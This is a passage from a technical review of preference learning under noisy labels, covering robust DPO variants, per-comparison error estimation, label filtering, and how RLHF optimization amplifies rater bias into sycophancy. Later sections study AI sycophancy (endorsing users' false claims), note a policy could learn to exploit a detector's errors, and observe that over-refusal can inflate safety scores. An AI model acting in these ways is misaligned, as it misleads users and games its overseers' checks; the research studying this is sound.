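If ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant, random label flips rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so its minimum stays in the same place for any flip rate below one half. The ordinary loss lacks this property because ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) grows with the size of the margin m.

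The drawback is that the learned reward loses the sizes of the gaps between answers. Liang and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained with the sigmoid loss gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer raters choose more than half the time, so it treats a 51–49 preference like a 99–1 preference. Nishimori and colleagues answer that the ranking is enough, because if the learned reward orders all answers correctly, the trained policy earns more true reward than the starting policy. They assume unlimited data, some chance of every pair appearing, and error rates that don't depend on the pair's content. The guarantee is also weak, since any improvement satisfies it. A policy trained on a reward without meaningful gap sizes may change as much for a trivial gain as for a large one.

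The first test used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With clean labels, the model trained with the ordinary loss picked the larger digit in 89.8% of test pairs, and the model trained with the sigmoid loss did so in 91.2%. With 30% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 66.2% for the ordinary loss and 80.9% for the sigmoid loss. With 40% flipped, it was 58.3% and 68.8%.

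The differences were much smaller for language models. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. The table gives its win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
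| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than DPO, even though the researchers gave it the exact rate of the added flips. The sigmoid loss did better, but more than half of its lead on both datasets was there before they added any flips. Errors already in the data may explain that part of the lead, or the sigmoid loss may suit these models better.

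With the ordinary loss, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the digit model's score by 31 points and the language model's by only about 5. A likely reason is that the digit model trained on its data 100 times, which gave it many chances to memorize wrong labels, while the language model trained on each comparison only once.

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, mixes the ordinary loss with the sigmoid loss:

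[4α/(1 + α)²] · [ℓ(m) + α·σ(−m)].

In ROPO's main experiments, α is 14, so the sigmoid term carries 14 times the weight of the ordinary loss. ROPO keeps some of the ordinary loss because it preserves degrees of preference, which might otherwise be lost along with minority views. ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest losses and trains again on the rest. For the prompt in each discarded pair, it generates new answers, pairs them with the original ones and labels the originals as better.

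Discarding high-loss pairs helps only if flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones, and the ordinary DPO loss separates the two poorly. Suppose 30% of a dataset's labels are flipped and attentive raters would split 60–40 on every pair. Liang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss is then sure to separate flipped labels from correct ones only when the model's predicted probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. The sigmoid loss is sure to separate them when the probabilities are within 50 points. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, flipped labels made up 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses and about 34% of those with the highest DPO losses.

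With 40% of the summary labels altered, Mistral 7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was 75.8% with ROPO and 49.6% with DPO. ROPO already led by 16 points with no labels altered, and it trained on different data because it discards and resamples pairs. An UltraFeedback experiment tested the loss, discarding and resampling in stages. At 40% flips, changing the loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Also discarding pairs raised it to 88.1%, and then adding new pairs left it at 87.7%. Without added flips, the new loss alone scored 89.2%, slightly below the 90.6% of the baseline, a published DPO model.

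Hölder-DPO, from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), limits the influence of outliers more strictly. DPO in effect minimizes a KL divergence between the data and the model, which a few bad labels can distort badly. Hölder-DPO instead uses the Hölder divergence, a generalization that includes less sensitive measures. The paper proves that a flipped label's influence on the fitted model falls to zero as the label becomes more extreme, whereas with ROPO at α = 14 it levels off at about a quarter of its maximum. The paper also uses the method to find mislabeled pairs.

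All these losses give less weight to labels that contradict the model. When the model has learned something false, the labels that could correct it contradict it most, so they lose influence too.

### A separate error term for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the idea of a common flip rate. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison i its own error term δᵢ, so that the recorded choice has probability σ(mᵢ + δᵢ). Training fits the reward and the error terms together by minimizing the average of

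−log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ·|δᵢ|.

A large δᵢ can explain a label that the reward cannot, but the penalty λ makes each such explanation costly, so most terms stay at zero. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty in the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. For given scores, the best value is

δᵢ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ, 0 ).

If λ is 0.6 and the recorded winner scores 2 points below the loser, δᵢ is 1.59, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 0.6 instead of 0.88. In general, R3M is the ordinary loss with the size of this gradient capped at λ for every label.

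The next table shows the pull from a single label, calculated from the formulas, when the model's scores agree with the label by 2 points, contradict it by 2 and contradict it by 6. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back. The losses have different overall scales, so the changes within each row matter more than the differences between rows.

| Loss | Agree by 2 | Contradict by 2 | Contradict by 6 |
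|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| R3M, λ = 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

R3M's guarantee covers different label errors than robust DPO's does. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of order (s + k)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, k the number of possible prompt–answer combinations and n the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a finite set of prompts and answers, and limits on the size of the rewards and error terms. The corrupted labels can follow any pattern, including deliberate sabotage, but must be rare. If a fixed share of labels flips, s grows as fast as n and the bound never approaches zero, so the theorem gives no assurance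 at the 20% or 40% flip rates common in experiments.

The researchers tested R3M on simulated robots with several kinds of labeling error, scoring each result as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieved. When they made a simulated rater's choices much more random, a one-legged robot called Hopper scored 0.65 with R3M and 0.36 with the ordinary loss. They also flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest gaps in true reward, which are the most damaging to get wrong. With a quarter of the pairs flipped, another robot, HalfCheetah, scored 0.21 with R3M and 0.09 with the ordinary loss, so both methods largely failed. With about 6% flipped, the ordinary loss did slightly better, at 0.94 against 0.90.

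For language models, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on existing datasets without adding errors, and used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On HH-RLHF, R3M won 63.5% of comparisons and DPO 57.2%, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points. SLiC-HF, an older method with no error terms, won 62.6%. On Reddit summaries, R3M won 62.3% and DPO 60.0%. A simple filter, which involved training once, dropping the pairs with small learned gaps and training again, won 63.2% on the summaries but took twice the computation.

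R3M gave nonzero error terms to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the rest, which suggests that the terms pick out doubtful labels. However, the share flagged does not measure how many labels are wrong, because it depends on the choice of λ.

### Whether the ordinary loss needs correcting

Since random flips preserve the order of answers, training may average them out without any correction. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines when this happens for DPO and two related methods, measuring how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. Im and Li assume that examples with opposite preferences form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and that training stops early, as it often does in practice. If the clusters are tight and far apart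 and there is plenty of data, the error stays near zero until the flip rate approaches one half.

When the clusters are looser or closer together, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Robust DPO's guarantee contains the same factor. Neither result is evidence that correcting the loss reduces the data needed at high flip rates.

Im and Li tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that Anthropic built to probe for particular traits. Each dataset has two groups of examples, and these were much closer together for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for "willingness to make acausal trades", a concept from decision theory. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell sooner for the safety trait. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and use a robust method when it is small. Their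 advice fits the experiments on the corrected losses, which helped most when a model had many chances to memorize its labels.

Averaging works only if the errors are unrelated to the content of the answers, and a correction with one fixed ε assumes the same. When Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the answers, robust DPO ranked fewer clean test pairs correctly than plain DPO in three of four experiments at a 40% flip rate.

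## The case for estimating error rates comparison by comparison

The error rate probably varies from one comparison to another. Raters rarely prefer a reply that breaks an explicit instruction, but they often disagree about which of two reasonable replies is better. Some methods therefore estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then correct the doubtful labels, give them less weight or discard them.

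A single error rate can fail even when it is right on average. Suppose attentive raters would choose the better answer 90% of the time in every comparison. Labels flip with probability 0.02 in the easy half of the dataset and 0.38 in the hard half, which averages 0.2. The better answer then wins 88.4% of the easy comparisons and 59.6% of the hard ones. The correction for a flip rate of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each winning rate and divides by 0.6, which gives 114% and 66%. No reward gap can produce a 114% chance, so training keeps widening the gap in the easy comparisons. In the hard ones, the estimated gap is 0.66 instead of 2.20.

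### Why noisy labels alone cannot reveal the rates

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 60% of the recorded choices. Attentive raters might prefer A 60% of the time with no flips, 70% of the time with a flip rate of 0.25, or always with a flip rate of 0.4. All three explanations fit the data equally well, and more labels for the same pair would make the 60% estimate more precise without distinguishing between them.

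If the whole dataset has one flip rate, other comparisons help to determine it. At a rate of 0.25, no answer can win more than 75% of the time, so an answer that wins 95% of the time rules that rate out. But if every comparison has its own rate, that answer's wins are no evidence about the rate for A and B. Statisticians call such a rate unidentifiable, because different values of it predict exactly the same data.

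Research on classification handles this by adding assumptions. The most common one, according to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), is that the error rate depends only on the true class, which again gives global rates. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) instead assumes that similar examples have similar error rates, because people tend to mislabel lookalikes in the same way. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each example into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to errors, and proves that the rates are identifiable if one can recover the second part. Researchers usually cannot confirm assumptions like these from noisy labels.

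Repeated labels can also help estimate error rates. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify that example's error rates, provided each label carries some information about the truth. The proof uses Kruskal's theorem, which requires the labels to be independent once the truth is fixed. This condition fails when raters fall for the same false answer. The approach also requires all three labels to share a single truth, so it fails in the 60% example if each rater has their own preference. HH-RLHF records only one choice per comparison, which is too few for this approach.

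### CleanRM: calibrating the rates on a few checked labels

Another way to identify the rates is to check some labels. CleanRM (Pan and colleagues, October 2026) uses a small set of clean labels that developers might get from experts or repeated annotation. It works on single answers marked good (1) or bad (0). Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between two answers to future work, so their results are only indirect evidence about pairwise preference data.

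The method first uses a small network to predict two error rates from a language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer. μ is the chance that a good answer gets a bad mark, and ν is the chance that a bad answer gets a good mark. A persuasive but false answer might have a high ν, and an accurate but blunt answer might have a high μ.

CleanRM then uses the rates to invert each recorded label r:

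recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither number makes sense as a label, but on average they equal the true label. A good answer gets a 1 with probability 0.9, so its recovered label averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A bad answer gets a 1 with probability 0.3, so its recovered label averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

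Next, CleanRM matches the noisy examples to the clean ones by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. The cost of matching a noisy example i to a clean example j is

ℓ(recovered label of i, clean label of j) + squared distance between their representations.

Training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce the penalty of the matching with the lowest total penalty. The distance term ties labels to content. Without it, the two sets could have the same overall share of good answers but differ on which answers are good.

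Finally, CleanRM trains the reward model with a corrected loss. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the losses the model would incur for a good and a bad label, the corrected losses are

recorded good: [(1 − ν)·ℓ(1) − μ·ℓ(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)

recorded bad: [(1 − μ)·ℓ(0) − ν·ℓ(1)] / (1 − μ − ν).

When the two rates are equal, this is the unbiased loss behind robust DPO. With the true rates, it again equals the clean loss on average. The correction puts the largest weights on the noisiest examples. At μ = ν = 0.05, the loss for the recorded label has a weight of 1.06. At μ = ν = 0.4, that weight rises to 3, and the loss for the opposite label has a weight of −2. Mistakes in the estimated rates therefore matter most for the hardest answers.

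Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones under certain assumptions, but the proof replaces each recorded label with its expected value. Training has only one recorded label per answer. For any valid rates, the inversion turns a recorded 1 into 1 or more and a recorded 0 into 0 or less, so raising the rates never brings a recovered label closer to either clean value. If the matching penalty grows with the distance between labels, minimizing it sets both rates to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the procedure finds the right rates, and the case for CleanRM depends on its experiments.

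These experiments used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues converted the original ratings to good or bad labels, treated those labels as correct, kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest. To vary the error rate across answers, they trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predicted probabilities to set the probability of flipping each answer's label. The errors follow a pattern that a reward model can compute, so they may be easier to estimate than people's errors.

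The table gives R² on uncorrupted test data. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates with a different loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
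| TrainRef, the strongest competitor | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The second row is the most direct test of a global rate. Replacing the separate estimates with a single number reduced CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer by more than two thirds. However, the global version also used the same rate for both kinds of error and dropped the matching to clean data, so the variation between answers may not explain the whole drop. The version in the third row puts the estimated rates into the probability model instead, as Christiano and colleagues did, and it worked less well.

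CleanRM had the highest R² in the 21-method comparison, though several competitors had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset. None of the competitors trained on the clean labels alone, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels helped. The method did not need many clean labels. On UltraFeedback, the gains leveled off once it used about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. With average error rates of 0.20 and a fifth of the clean set, R² was still above 0.47.

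Pan and colleagues also trained language models against reward models fitted to the corrupted PKU-SafeRLHF data. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. They then measured the share of safe answers on three sets of adversarial prompts, using DeepSeek-V4 Flash as the judge.

| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
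|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no correction | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, TrainRef | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no correction | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TrainRef | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

These are large improvements, but a policy that refused too much would also score well, because the prompts were all attempts to get harmful answers and the judge counted any refusal as safe. Training lasted only 20 steps, which Pan and colleagues found was enough to align the policies without overoptimization, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrected reward would stay reliable under stronger optimization.

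### Tying the rate to the pair or the rater

Two other methods need no clean labels because they restrict what the error rate can depend on. Flip-aware DPO, from Xu and colleagues, predicts a flip probability ε for each pair from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards that DPO implies for them. For each of these features, it uses the average over the two answers and the size of the difference between them. It then replaces the single error rate in the older loss for random responses with each pair's ε.

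When a label contradicts the policy's scores by 2 points, ordinary DPO gives it a gradient weight of 0.88. Flip-aware DPO gives it a weight of 0.60 if the label's estimated error rate, ε, is 0.05, but only 0.05 if ε is 0.4. The weight is zero at ε = 0.5 and negative above that, so the method then trains toward the answer the rater rejected.

The features are the same whichever answer won, so the method can learn that errors are common when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that the errors favor the longer one. Its guarantee is also partly circular, because Xu and colleagues' proof that training finds the right flip model assumes that the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly. In practice, they train the policy briefly, fit the flip model to its predictions, and then alternate between the two.

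With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, Llama 3.1 8B ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly when trained with flip-aware DPO and 65.0% when trained with DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 68.5% with flip-aware DPO and 56.1% with DPO. A smaller model, Pythia 1B, did about as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, which suggests that the method had largely identified which labels were wrong.

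The simulated errors made this easier, because Xu and colleagues generated them with a model of the same form as the method's own, using the same family of features, and flipped every label whose predicted flip probability exceeded a threshold. They restricted the method to length features to create some mismatch. On data without added flips, the method raised Pythia's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left its win rate unchanged at about 67%. There is some evidence, then, that the method handles errors already in the data, but much less than the headline results suggest.

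Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, tie the error rate to the rater instead. Each rater has a reliability η, the probability that a label from that rater is correct. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p·η / [p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η)].

Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a 20% chance. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, so the label is probably right. If the rater's reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27. RE-PO trains on both possible labels, with weights w and 1 − w, and then resets each rater's reliability to the average w of that rater's labels. Repeating these steps is called expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden quantities. Statisticians have used it to assess unreliable annotators since the 1970s.

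This approach needs records of who made each label. Without them, all labels share one reliability, which amounts to a global flip rate. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities when the model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated, but a badly misaligned starting model could give low reliability to the raters who are right.

Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to DPO and three related methods, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, RE-PO generally improved results, by up to 7.0 percentage points. It also did better than its standard counterparts on MultiPref, which has labels from several raters.

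### Voting and filtering

Other methods look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. An early example is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), in which Wang, Zheng and colleagues repaired the training data using the same ten reward models' votes that produced the 25% estimate for HH-RLHF. They ranked the pairs by average score gap, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two tenths with the most negative gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training.

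For full training, Wang and colleagues either flipped or smoothed the labels with negative gaps, then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but it rose steadily with the reward models trained on the altered labels. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with these models clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

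How the reward models compared depended on the test labels. The uncorrected model reached a higher peak than the repaired ones on the original validation labels, but the repaired models were steadier and did better overall on labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues interpret the uncorrected model's higher peak as overfitting to noise. This is plausible, but the interpretation depends on GPT-4's labels being closer to the truth.

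A model that checks its own training data can become more confident in its mistakes. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this with Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks the pairs in which it scores the recorded winner furthest above the loser, and the other model trains on those pairs. If developers expect 20% of labels to be wrong, each model passes on 80% of the batch. Training also moves from easy pairs to harder ones, partly to keep the two models at a similar level.

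The next table gives the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models trained on HH-RLHF with random flips. RewardBench is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Test set and method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, ordinary training | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF, collaborative training | 72.4% | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| RewardBench, ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
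| RewardBench, collaborative training | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The gain on RewardBench was 10 to 11 points at every noise level, including with no added flips. The gain may come from removing errors already in HH-RLHF, or from some other effect of training on easier and more consistent pairs. A version in which each model filtered its own data did worse, which supports using a second model. But the added flips were random, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method works when errors depend on the answers.

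SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, filters labels by partial transport. It matches each recorded label to the reward model's predictions for similar answers, and treats a match as poor when the label and the predictions disagree. Ordinary transport has to match every example, but partial transport matches only a chosen share and leaves out the poorest matches, so those labels have no effect on training. The best share was roughly one minus the noise rate. SelectiveRM and Collaborative Reward Modeling therefore both treat individual labels differently but still need an estimate of the overall error rate.

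On corrupted versions of the three datasets later used for CleanRM, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Leaving examples out helped more than matching answers by content. On HelpSteer, R² reached 0.279 when SelectiveRM left examples out and matched by label alone, and 0.259 when it kept every example and matched by both label and content. Safety gains after reinforcement learning were modest. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT.

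The two papers corrupted the data differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Pan and colleagues ran both methods on the same data for the CleanRM paper. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM, which used no clean labels, scored 0.286, and CleanRM scored 0.343.

### Correct labels that look wrong

The main objection to filtering is that a correct label can look like an error. Suppose a reward model has learned that detailed answers usually win, and a careful rater picks a brief answer because the detailed one gives the wrong dose of a drug. That label has a high loss. A second reward model trained on similar data will probably also score the detailed answer higher, and most labels on similar answers will probably favor detail. Collaborative Reward Modeling and SelectiveRM would tend to drop the label. A vote among reward models might flip it, which is worse because training would then reward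 the wrong dose.

Zhang and colleagues describe the high-loss pairs in HH-RLHF as potentially difficult or noisy, but their measurements don't distinguish difficult pairs from noisy ones. They defend filtering by showing that a policy trained with a reward model fitted to the most consistent half of the data did better than one whose reward model used all of it. This is good evidence that high-loss labels in HH-RLHF do more harm than good on the whole. It conflicts with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that dropping the less confident labels on summaries made the reward model less accurate. Average results can also improve while accuracy on the hardest comparisons falls, and only a test on hard comparisons with carefully checked labels would reveal that.

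In the CleanRM paper, Pan and colleagues raise the same objection to filters, so they keep every example and correct its loss instead. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision, but it protects the label about the drug dose only if the estimated error rates are right. Accurate estimates would require a clean set with examples of similar mistakes that ordinary raters missed, checked by people who don't share those raters' preference for detail.

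## The case that a shared bias is the real danger

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and raters compare a reply that endorses it with one that corrects it. In one dataset, attentive raters would always choose the correction, but 40% of the labels are flipped at random. In another, every label records what the rater meant, and 60% of the choices go to the endorsement. If raters choose independently, two of them will give the same label 52% of the time in both datasets, so we can't use agreement rates to distinguish the datasets. But a reward model fitted to the first dataset scores the correction higher, though by too small a margin, while one fitted to the second scores the endorsement higher.

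A corrected loss can restore the margin in the first dataset, but it has nothing to correct in the second because the reward model already predicts the raters' choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues accordingly attribute sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, to raters' preferences rather than to a failure to model them. They show how training can turn a modest bias in the labels into the policy's usual behavior.

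### How optimization multiplies a leaning

Shapira and colleagues write the exact solution of the RLHF objective as an answer's probability under the starting policy times e^(βr)/Z, where Z is the average of e^(βr) over that policy's answers. Their β is one divided by the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger β means stronger optimization. The DPO and PPO formulas use the opposite convention.

Let g be any measure of an answer's behavior, such as 1 if it agrees with a false claim and 0 if it does not. After training, the average of g is the starting policy's average of g·e^(βr)/Z. Since e^(βr)/Z itself averages 1, subtracting the old average of g leaves a covariance:

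change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

taken over answers from the starting policy. A behavior becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high exponentiated reward. Under weak optimization this is roughly β · Cov(g, r), so the ordinary covariance with the reward gives the direction.

For a yes/no behavior, let p be its starting rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) among answers with and without it. The formula becomes

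change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

which is the same as multiplying the odds of the behavior by m₁/m₀.

If raters favor agreement 60 to 40, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have the same reward, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β. A starting policy that agrees with false claims 10% of the time has 1:9 odds of agreement. At β = 5 the odds grow 7.6-fold to about 0.84:1, so the policy agrees 46% of the time. At β = 10 they grow 58-fold, and it agrees 87% of the time.

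The table repeats the calculation for the shift from 50% to 53% in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothetical example and for the dataset with 40% random flips, where the correction still wins 60% of the time.

| How often agreement wins | Start | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 10% | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 40% (random flips) | 10% | 7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

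For equally inconsistent labels, stronger optimization reduces false agreement when raters' errors are random and increases it when those errors favor agreement.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy is so confident that the user's opinion barely affects its answers. This limits the rise in false agreement only while optimization is weak. The 60–40 leaning raises false agreement from 0.1% to about 5% at β = 10 and 77% at β = 20.

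Best-of-n sampling has an exact counterpart:

change in average g = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. In the worked example, the selected answer agrees with the false claim whenever at least one of the n draws does, so the rate is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 34% at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16. The strength of the leaning drops out, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and a 51–49 preference would give the same result. Real answers also differ in other qualities, so a slight leaning would decide fewer of the selections.

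### Which comparisons matter

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. Comparing two agreeing answers only affects how they rank against each other. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer beats the correcting one.

Raters never follow the model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of a poor fit. If the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average, a 60–40 leaning is sure to produce a positive average gap.

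Agreement can win most comparisons without having a positive gap, though, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which endorses something plainly dangerous, wins 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 3.89, or about −0.02. Extremely light optimization would reduce agreement slightly. By β = 1 it increases agreement, because training has moved probability from the dangerous answers to the ordinary agreeable ones.

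Strong optimization can also reduce false agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the best 5% score 3. The average reward is then 1 for agreement and 0.15 for correction, and at β = 1 false agreement rises from 10% to 13%. At β = 2 it falls to 4%, because the few excellent corrections now dominate. So the difference in average reward predicts the direction of change only for weak optimization. Under stronger optimization, the direction depends on which kind of answer scores highest.

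### The smallest penalty that cancels the effect

To stop false agreement from increasing, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. This multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), so the odds of agreement stay where they started when

e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀, which gives λ = (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀).

If the formula gives a negative number, the reward already discourages false agreement and λ is zero. In the worked example, log(m₁/m₀) is β · ln 1.5, so λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, at every β. This penalty exactly removes the bonus that the raters' leaning added. When rewards vary within the groups, the right penalty depends on how hard the policy is optimized. In the example with dangerous answers, it is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 10, so a penalty set for light optimization would be too small for heavier optimization.

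Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the least intrusive correction, as measured by KL divergence. Among all policies that agree with a false claim no more often than the starting policy does, the penalized one is closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The correction changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone. It does not reduce the starting policy's rate of agreement with false claims, so a policy that began by endorsing 10% of them still endorses 10%.

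A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a version with one λ for all false-claim prompts, which holds agreement constant only on average. Both versions require the developer to know which claims are false and to detect whether an answer endorses them. An answer can endorse a claim implicitly or by omission, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measured agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

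### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions where the user either adds a wrong guess or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 putting accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

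On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models. The largest model is small by current standards, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether scale would help.

The result also means that corrections scored higher on most prompts. Where agreement scored higher, that does not prove that raters were the cause. A reward model that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones would score the wrong one higher about half the time, which could account for some of the 30–40%. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the reward models may also have favored the encouraging style of the agreeing answers, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favorite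 color and suggests blue.

In the second test, they checked whether the measured leaning predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the score gap and applied best-of-n to a different language model, a Llama 3 model without RLHF training. As n grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and less common on the others. Some effect of this kind was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the leaning and selected the answers. But the test also showed that a leaning measured on deliberately written answers carried over to another model's ordinary answers. A version of that Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, though this compares only one pair of models.

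The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets none of these conditions, and that the resulting errors could change the predicted effect.

### Sycophancy without biased labels

The covariance formula holds even when the reward is unbiased. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a more general version that applies to each step of training. The average level of any trait of the output changes by the covariance between that trait and the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to describe how selection for one trait also changes traits correlated with it. Shapira and colleagues' theorem is the special case in which the ratio is e^(βr)/Z.

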